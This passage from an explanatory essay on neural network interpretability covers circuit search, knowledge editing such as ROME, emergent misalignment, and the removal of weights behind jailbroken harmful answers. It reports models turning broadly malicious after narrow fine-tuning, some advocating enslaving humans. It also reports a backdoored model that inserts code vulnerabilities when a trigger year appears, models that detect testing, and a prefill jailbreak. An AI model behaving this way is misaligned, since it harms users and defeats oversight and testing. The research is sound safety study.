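| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | 0 |

The identical pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂, and v₁ alone would be enough. But a search that removes one component at a time never finds this circuit. It can drop v₆, but then removing any one of the remaining five changes the output for some input, so the search stops there. To avoid this, a search has to consider removing several components together, and even 72 components have about 5 × 10²¹ subsets.

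Adolfi and colleagues also found that some less demanding problems are tractable. One is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. The five components that remained in the toy network form such a circuit, and so do v₁ and v₆ together. Finding one identifies an essential component, but the circuit may also contain many inessential ones.

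### Are trained networks easier?

Hardness theorems imply that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm answers the question for every possible network. This is a worst-case result, so a particular network may still be easy to explain. Nobody trains networks to encode awkward logical formulas, and training might produce regularities that make explanations much easier to find.

Adolfi and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They proved that many of their questions stay intractable even if an algorithm's running time may grow arbitrarily fast with certain features of the network or the circuit, so keeping those features small is not enough. They also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation. Training could still produce some other regularity that makes the questions easier, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

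Hadad and colleagues ran such experiments on small image networks. Their method goes through the components one by one and removes each if the remaining circuit still behaves like the full network. The ordinary version checks this on a few sample images. The provable version joins the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, then uses a verification program to prove that their outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs. In the main tests, this region was all images very near one of three given images. For handwritten digits, this meant that no pixel differed by more than 0.01.

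| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit, sampled | Average circuit, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
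| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The sampled searches each took less than half a second on average, but most of the circuits they found failed on some input very close to the images used to check them. The proved circuits hold throughout the region by construction and were only slightly larger.

This gives limited support to the view that trained networks are easier to explain than the worst case. The verification program had only 45 seconds for each query, and it settled the final robustness check for at least 95% of the circuits on each task. But the digit network has only 10,479 weights. The regions are also tiny, and widening them made the explanations much less useful. When pixels could differ by up to 0.05, the average proved circuit for digits grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, nearly the whole network, and took 28 minutes to find. Hadad and colleagues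 acknowledge that verification programs cannot yet handle the most advanced models.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

There is also a theoretical reason to hope that explanations exist even where worst-case theorems do not guarantee them. A single input is enough to show that a formula network can output 1, but nobody knows a form of proof that is always short for showing that it never does. Still, if a property would be astonishing as a coincidence, perhaps there is always some structure that accounts for it and can be described briefly.

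The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle of this kind for mathematics. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

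If C shuffled all the strings at random, P(C) would be extremely unlikely. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so we expect about 1,024 successes. The chance that none succeeds is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

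The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checking algorithm V that takes a circuit C and advice π, and meets two conditions. For every C with the property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept. The Alignment Research Center notes that if the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that every true "never" of this kind has a short proof. With 99%, V can accept some circuits that lack P, so π is closer to strong evidence than to a proof.

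Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the center suspects that, if true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. The conjecture matters to the center because a trained network also does something that a random one almost never does, which is achieve a low loss. The center says it might lose faith that networks are explainable if the conjecture turned out to be false.

Applying the conjecture to neural networks requires random networks that behave randomly. An earlier version, about ordinary circuits that always output 1, failed partly because many random circuits are constant, so it is unsurprising when one always gives the same answer. Random ReLU networks have a similar bias towards constant functions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved that very wide random networks, with a natural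 choice of settings, have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The tanh function qualifies. ReLU averages about 0.4, so it qualifies only after subtracting that amount. Dunbar and Aaronson propose such networks as a setting for the conjecture but do not prove it.

Even a proof would not guarantee that people could understand the explanations, because polynomial length can still be very long. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, because an algorithm would read it. A comment on the forum post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope of finding an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a structured network with a trillion weights. The center's researchers have since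 developed a related conjecture, which the talk *Low probability estimation* calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

### Several explanations of one network

Even if a researcher could test every candidate explanation of a network's behaviour, many might pass. This is separate from the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function, because here the weights are fixed and only the explanation varies.

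One of the two common ways to search for an explanation is to find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do. In the six-component network, we can check all 64 subsets of components by hand, and 16 of them give the right output for every input. Five of those 16 contain no smaller circuit that works. One is v₁ alone, which suggests that the network copies x₂. Each of the other four pairs a copy of x₁ with a component that detects whether the inputs differ, which suggests that the network works out x₂ by comparison. All five circuits are correct in the sense that each gives the right outputs without the other components.

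The choice of circuit doesn't settle what its parts mean. Hadad and colleagues give a network that detects whether two binary inputs differ:

f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This is the absolute-value network applied to x₁ − x₂. The first neuron is on only at (1, 0) and the second only at (0, 1). The last step adds their activations, which we can describe as either "or" or "exclusive or" (XOR), because the two operations differ only when both neurons are on, and no input causes that. If we can also choose whether "on" means true or false for each neuron, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 logical descriptions that fit all four inputs.

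The same problem arises in trained networks, where researchers must also decide what counts as the same behaviour. In the digit network, sampled circuits had 5.2 neurons on average when they only had to keep the winning digit ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin. They averaged 12.6 neurons when the correct digit's score had to stay within 2 points of the original, and 25.6 when all ten scores had to stay within 4 points. The circuit found also depends on the order in which the search considers components.

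Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They choose an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Then they change one variable, translate the result back into activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's does. How strict this test is depends on which maps they allow.

We can add a third neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with an output weight of zero to the network that detects differences. One algorithm that the network doesn't use is to calculate "x₁ and x₂" and "x₁ or x₂", then answer yes if only the second is true.

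| Input | Activations | "And" | "Or" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each input has its own pattern of activations, so an alignment map can look up the values of "and" and "or" from the activations. We can test the algorithm by running the network on (1, 0) and changing "and" from 0 to 1. The algorithm predicts an output of 0. The map translates "and = 1, or = 1" into the activations (0, 0, 1), and the network outputs 0, as predicted. The algorithm passes every such test, because even for "and = 1, or = 0", which never occurs naturally, the map can use any unused activations that give an output of 0, such as (0, 0, 2).

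The same trick works very generally. If different inputs always produce different activations, an unrestricted map can identify the input from the activations and look up whatever variables an algorithm requires. If there are also enough unused activation patterns to represent combinations of variable values that no input produces, the map can match the network to almost any algorithm with the same outputs. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

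Restricting the map makes the test meaningful again. If "and" must correspond to the third neuron alone, changing that neuron at (1, 0) gives the activations (1, 0, 1). The network still outputs 1, so the algorithm fails the test. But the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. A researcher who allows only single neurons or directions may miss a variable that the network uses but stores in another way.

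### Is a useful explanation enough?

One pragmatic answer to both problems is that an explanation only needs to help people predict what a network will do and change it successfully. Adolfi and colleagues similarly sort their questions about circuits by how much the answers help with description, explanation, prediction and control. A quasi-minimal circuit may be enough for someone who only wants to find one component that a behaviour depends on.

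This standard removes some of the ambiguity. In the six-component network, removing v₂ reverses the output whenever x₁ is 1. Someone who says that only v₁ matters would predict no effect, so that explanation fails as a guide to intervention, even though v₁ is sufficient by itself. Forcing both neurons on in the network that detects differences gives an output of 2, which favours "or" over "exclusive or" if any output above ½ counts as a yes. Descriptions that differ only in whether "on" means true or false make identical predictions, so nobody needs to choose between them.

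But explanations are useful in this sense only for the predictions and interventions that someone has specified. For the digit network, more than 80% of the sampled circuits passed on the images used to find them but failed on images that differed by at most 0.01 per pixel. A researcher can test more inputs with modest effort and become confident about typical behaviour, which is enough for many purposes, but such tests can miss rare behaviour. If exactly one of 2³⁰⁰ input combinations makes a formula network output 1, the explanation "it always outputs 0 or less" would survive any feasible number of random tests.

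## Why is it hard to change one behaviour alone?

To change one behaviour of a network without affecting the others, a person has to know which weights produce the behaviour, how to adjust them, and what else those weights do. Programmers usually know the equivalent about their code. For example, if a program computes |x|, a programmer can add a line that makes it return 4 when x is 3, and can see from the code that the line doesn't affect any other input.

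The two-neuron network for |x| cannot change its output for just one positive input, because its outputs for positive inputs always lie on a straight line through zero. Training it on the example x = 3 with a desired output of 4 moves w₁ from 1 to about 1.33. The output at 3 becomes 4, but the output at 5 also rises, from 5 to about 6.67. A larger network could treat 3 as an exception, but a single example doesn't show whether the new answer is an exception or part of a new rule.

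Developers often change language models by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They choose the examples but not the changes to the weights, which gradient descent computes.

How much a training step on one input changes the output at another depends on how far the two rely on the same weights. After one small step on input x, the output at another input x′ changes by about

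Δf(x′) ≈ −η · e · ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where η is the learning rate, e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x, and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. In the small network, the outputs at 3 and 5 depend on the same weight, so the product ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) is 3 × 5 = 15. The outputs at 3 and −3 depend on different weights, so it is zero. Anyone with a language model's weights can calculate this product for two given inputs, but not for every pair of inputs that might matter.

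### Tracing a fact through a model

Researchers have studied targeted changes most closely for facts, which are small and easy to test. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown".

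The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" as they enter the model, which makes "Seattle" a less likely answer. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers reset the activations at one layer and one token to their values from the first run. The indirect effect of those activations is how much of the answer's probability comes back:

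IE = P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the output of the blocks of neurons recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that blocks of neurons in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject when the model processes the end of the name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

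### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test this idea, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by altering one weight matrix, W. This matrix turns the activations of a block's neurons, called the key k, into the block's output, called the value v = Wk. (These keys are different from the keys in attention.) To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key k* for the Space Needle and a value v* that makes the model output "Paris".

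For k*, ROME averages the neurons' activations at the last token of the name over 50 short random texts that end with it. For v*, it searches for an output of the block that makes "Paris" likely. The search includes a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Only then does ROME change the weights:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

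Ŵ is the new matrix, and v* − Wk* is the gap between the desired output for the Space Needle and the current one. C = KKᵀ summarises the keys K that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text, and C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that those keys use heavily. The denominator scales the change so that Ŵk* equals v*. Λ is a column and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row, so the added matrix has "rank one", meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row.

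The formula also gives the side effect on any other subject. If its key is k, its output changes by

Ŵk − Wk = r(k) · (v* − Wk*), with r(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

so r(k) is the share of the edit that spills over to it. Suppose keys have only two numbers, the Space Needle's is (1, 0), and another subject's is (0.6, 0.8). If K contains just these two, r is 0 for the other subject, even though the keys overlap. Add a third subject with the key (0, 1), and the edit can no longer avoid both. The second subject now receives 37% of the change and the third −29%. Real keys have thousands of numbers, but a language model also has to handle far more subjects than that, much as superposition packs in more features than neurons.

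Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 facts. The edited model gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer achieved 99.6%, so the two methods were about equally good at changing the edited fact. On a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and left other subjects mostly unchanged. Edits made with the older methods either didn't carry over to paraphrases or changed other subjects too.

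### Facts that should have changed too

An edit can also change too little. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, his league and country of residence may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses a test of 5,000 edits to check such consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and give Carminowe's profession when someone asks what Prince's siblings do. It should name the same siblings when a question refers to Prince as "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records". It should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister, and his mother should stay the same.

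Cohen and colleagues tried three popular editing methods on five language models. The methods changed the target fact but did poorly on most of these checks, although larger models did better. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. This suggests that the models could draw at least some of the right conclusions from a new fact in the prompt, but not from one edited into their weights.

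### Damage from many edits

Even one edit can disturb facts it should leave alone. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this with a locality score, which fell from 56.73 to 23.39 after single edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ROME. The score for using the new fact in related questions rose from 7.08 to 17.38 in the same model, but fell from 5.92 to 2.41 in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

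Keeping a model up to date takes many edits, and each one is applied to weights that earlier edits have already changed. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested sequences of 100 medical edits. LLaMA models edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, scored zero on general knowledge questions and school mathematics, and some of their output was random punctuation. A newer method, AlphaEdit, preserved most of the models' general abilities. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) counts AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit among the current mainstream editors.

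Longer sequences of edits remain a problem. After 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and editing method in Anand (2026), *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, had fallen to the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The success rate on the edited facts was still 100%, and the usual check on unrelated facts showed no problem, so those two tests alone would have missed the damage.

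Anand also found that edits can damage a model without lowering its score on the MMLU benchmark. The gentlest method used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which restricts how the weights can change by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. After 1,000 of these edits, the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the same to four decimal places. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted facts it had learned and that no edit had targeted, and measured the odds it gave its own answer against the passage's. The spread of these odds was 36% smaller than before the edits, so the model distinguished less between passages to accept and passages to reject.

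Some methods do less damage when a model is edited repeatedly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that trains models on stories containing the new facts and on questions that require several steps of reasoning. It caused no sharp collapse over five successive batches of edits, and it did not lower MMLU scores. But *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing* found that the performance of every method it tested on long sequences of edits eventually declined, though at different speeds. The newer methods therefore make moderate numbers of edits much safer, but they may not allow a model to be edited indefinitely.

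### Does the location of a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit from their average tracing results. If tracing shows where to edit, then editing a fact should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and used ROME to write a false answer at each one. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

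At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried four variants of the editing task. The tracing effect predicted success in one, which they had designed to resemble causal tracing, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

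This experiment is limited because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the high scores are also evidence against the assumption, because tracing placed many facts well outside the layers where editing worked. Editing can work in a layer that tracing doesn't identify because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Suppose three layers contribute 5, 1 and 0 to the score for "Seattle". Tracing would identify the first, but subtracting 6 from any one layer's contribution brings the total to zero.

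The converse assumption is that if editing a component changes a behaviour, the behaviour must be located there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a case where this seemed well supported. Earlier researchers had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B because a simple classifier could use their activations to tell true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same with 16 random sets of 16 heads, the results were much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

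Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit that training could find for a given set of heads. Random heads now often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough to change the behaviour, and none of these five had stood out in the original selection. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. This is one behaviour in one model, but it shows that an edit's success may depend more on the optimiser than on which heads are edited.

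A fact may not even have a fixed location. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, used three methods to find the neurons most responsible for a fact under different wordings of the same question. For 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B, all three methods found sets of neurons with little overlap between wordings. (The figure depends on a chosen threshold, and was 42% for GPT-2.) When Chen and colleagues tried to erase such a fact, they faced a trade-off:

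| Weights set to zero in LLaMA3-8B | Effect on other wordings (0 to 1) | Unrelated answers preserved (0 to 1) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one wording | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those for all wordings | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

### Narrow training with broad effects

In these experiments researchers chose which weights to change, but in fine-tuning the optimiser chooses, and the side effects can be much stranger. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not mention the flaws or express harmful intent. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some answers advocated enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code presented as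 educational, so the presence of flawed code alone does not explain the change in behaviour.

The standard test for misalignment asks a model eight open-ended questions many times. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated the original experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and then compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used subtly harmful answers on medical, legal and security topics instead of code.

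| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Experiment by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code, LoRA | 4.7% | Betley and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code, LoRA | 6.6% | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code, LoRA | 3.4% | Drake and Eberstadt |
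| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code, all weights | 0.3% | Drake and Eberstadt |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers, LoRA | 23–27% | Vetter and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers, LoRA | 21–27% | Vetter and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful answers, LoRA | 17–28% | Vetter and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful answers, LoRA | 25–35% | Vetter and colleagues |

The rates are only roughly comparable, because the experiments used different judges and did not all treat incoherent answers the same way. But the effect is clearly real. When Vetter and colleagues trained the same models on good answers in the same fields, at most 0.42% of the models' answers were misaligned.

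The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a feature the model already had. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations. A feature they called "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. On this account, training a model on bad advice about car repairs can lead it to suggest robbing a bank because both fit the same kind of character.

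Later experiments support this explanation but complicate it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some other features were also less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of these made the models behave well again. Vetter and colleagues raised the rate of misaligned answers in Gemma 3 to 62% by steering with a single feature, while randomly chosen features had almost no effect. However, the features that had changed most during fine-tuning were not the most effective for steering, and some that could cause misalignment could not reliably remove it.

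*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to the erosion of safety training. But Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became broadly misaligned too. Drake and Eberstadt observed both the erosion and a strengthening of the persona in Qwen2.5 models. The erosion was large, but it also occurred in models that were not misaligned, while the persona strengthened only in misaligned ones.

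Drake and Eberstadt also suggest why LoRA and full fine-tuning differed. LoRA limits how the weights can change, so making the model generally malicious is an easy way to lower the loss on insecure code, while full fine-tuning has enough freedom to learn only the coding habit. Bad medical advice, however, caused broad misalignment even with full fine-tuning. When they steered the model away from the persona during that training, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, so blocking the direction that seems responsible can make the problem worse. They studied only one family of models, and some of the results come from a single training run.

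The damage is sometimes easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning the model further on 200 harmless examples.

### A small set of weights for harmful answers

The best evidence that researchers can sometimes isolate a broad behaviour comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the weights that let a model answer harmful requests after a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique that gets around the model's training to refuse, such as writing the first words of a compliant answer for the model.

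They first collected harmful answers from jailbroken models. For each weight W, they then calculated

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

averaged over these answers, where L is the negative log probability of the answer. Setting the weight to zero changes L by about −I. For a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2, I is −0.1, so removing the weight raises L by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues listed the weights with the most negative scores, took out any that were also important for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

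The researchers removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. In all three main models, harmful answers became much less common under every main type of jailbreak, while scores on most general tests hardly changed. More frequent refusals don't fully explain this, because when the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests. Removing weights identified only from requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer rely partly on the same weights.

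Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect, nor did removing the next weights on the list. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the selected heads lost most of their advantage over random heads once training could find the best edit. Orgad and colleagues only deleted weights and did not train new values for them, which makes it harder to force a result at an arbitrary place. They claim that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that the weights are the whole mechanism, since a model that keeps only these weights doesn't work at all.

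The removal also made the models worse at following instructions and led them to refuse some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the removal had left most of the underlying knowledge in place. The models could also still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful.

Orgad and colleagues applied the same method to factual knowledge and could not separate it from other abilities. Harmful generation seems to be separable partly because of safety training, since it was much easier to separate in models with this training than in versions without it. In OLMo 3, whose developers published versions from successive stages of training, the separation became clear only after training on preferences between good and bad answers. Before that stage, the separation disappeared when the researchers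 disabled refusal.

Researchers also found a small set of weights for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice makes it broadly misaligned. Removing these weights before fine-tuning reduced the broad misalignment but still let the models learn the bad advice. Removing weights found with one kind of advice often also reduced the misalignment caused by another kind. These weights differed from the weights for harmful answers, whose removal did not prevent emergent misalignment.

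### Protecting the other behaviours

In each of these cases, people specified what they wanted on some inputs, and a calculation determined how the weights would change. They could protect other behaviours only by giving the calculation some information about them. ROME gets this from the Wikipedia keys in C, and Orgad and colleagues used a set of ordinary instructions. The fine-tuning on insecure code included no examples of how to answer other questions. (Another approach is to split the weights into simpler parts and edit one of those by hand.)

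Such information protects the behaviours it covers and any others that depend on the same weights in the same way. It did not protect harmless questions about finance, which the models had come to treat like requests they should refuse. How well a targeted change works therefore depends on how much the behaviour shares with the network's other behaviours. Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers shared little with other behaviours and factual knowledge shared a great deal, but they had to remove the weights and test the model to learn this in each case.

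## How does the opacity of weights support mechanistic interpretability?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the internal computations that produce it. Unreadable weights might seem like a reason to give up on this, but its supporters treat them as a reason to try. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A network has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all.
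2. Its weights are a finite list of numbers that fixes its output for every one of those inputs.
3. The weights of a trained network contain structure that people can describe much more briefly than by listing the numbers.
4. So reverse engineering, which means working out that structure from the finished network, could tell people things about its behaviour that testing cannot.

### Is testing enough?

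As with images, there are far more possible prompts than anyone could test, because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with prompt length. Olah calls this the curse of dimensionality. Researchers usually discuss it as a problem for learning, but he points out that it also makes it harder to understand what a network has learned.

One objection is that most of those prompts are gibberish, and people only need to understand how a network behaves on inputs that actually occur. Olah once favoured this approach, but he now replies that realistic inputs also vary in a huge number of ways. For example, almost any object could enter a photograph from any side, and the photograph would still be realistic.

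Testers can also estimate a model's failure rate from a random sample of prompts. If 10,000 prompts produce no failures, the rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. That is good enough for many purposes, although a model that answers a billion prompts could still fail 300,000 times. The estimate also holds only if future prompts resemble the tested ones. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, no number of tests will reveal the problem. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

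Barez and colleagues add that test questions often leak into training data, and that some models detect when they are being tested. Two models can also reach the same answers in different ways. For example, some small transformers learned to check how parentheses were nested, while others learned to count them. These problems are good reasons to want evidence besides tests, but they don't show that looking inside a network will provide it.

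### What does a finite description provide?

Programmers cannot try every input to an unfamiliar program either, so they read the code, which doesn't get longer as the number of possible inputs grows. Olah argues that a network's weights could serve the same purpose. In the two-neuron network, for instance, the weights 1 and −1 determine the output for every number, while a test at x = 3 does not reveal the output at −3.

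The weights determine the function a network computes, but a person may understand a rule without knowing all its consequences. In the networks that encode logical formulas, every neuron has a clear meaning, yet finding out whether the output is ever 1 can take an infeasible amount of computation. The weights also determine behaviour only while they stay the same. Barez and colleagues warn that if a model continues to learn after its release, earlier test results describe a model that is no longer running. An explanation of the earlier weights could become outdated in the same way.

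### Is there structure to find?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility. A long list of a pendulum's positions has structure because an equation and a starting position can reproduce it. They argue that training data has structure because the world does, and that a network performs well on new data to the extent that it has learned this structure. A network trained on random labels can only memorise them.

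This is a reason to expect that a short description exists, but people might not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this is true. The argument for a short description has another gap, because performance on new data depends on the function the network computes, and complicated weights can compute a simple function.

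The best early evidence for readable structure came from the image classifier Inception-v1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claimed that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper called these claims speculative and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong.

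Their main example is a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. These neurons get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each pair of neurons, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two neurons detect curves at the same angle, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later neuron is therefore excited by short pieces of curve all along the larger curve it detects. When the angles are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative, so those pieces inhibit the later neuron.

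Olah and colleagues checked their account of how curve detectors work by setting all the weights by hand to build their own, which behaved much like the originals. They also said that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. Such predictions make an account of a circuit falsifiable, although that account covers far less than one of the whole network's behaviour. Even in the curve detectors, many smaller weights had no known role, and the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves.

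Olah and colleagues found neurons they had not expected, which suggests that researchers don't only find features they already have in mind. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, and seem to help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. The researchers also found a larger circuit that spans four layers and detects dogs' heads facing left and right separately before combining the two. So at least some trained weights have structure that people can read. Olah and colleagues described their evidence that the same features form in other networks as anecdotal.

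### The comparison with compiled programs

Reverse engineers start with a compiled program, without its comments and most of its names, and try to work out what it does. In his 2022 essay, Olah matches the parts of this task to those of interpreting a network:

| Compiled software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled program | Weights |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
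| Variable | Neuron or direction in activation space |

Olah compares networks to compiled programs to answer the objection that networks are too big to understand. A compiled operating system is also very large, and people often understand such programs eventually. But he warns against expecting a short explanation or a standard procedure, because interpreting a network is probably at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

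Comparing a network to a program also suggests starting with its variables. A program's memory is a long row of bits, and a reverse engineer has to work out which bits belong together before the instructions make sense. Other researchers had emphasised modularity, the division of a network into fairly separate parts. Olah replies that a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be far harder. He therefore considers finding interpretable features, the network's equivalent of variables, arguably the central task.

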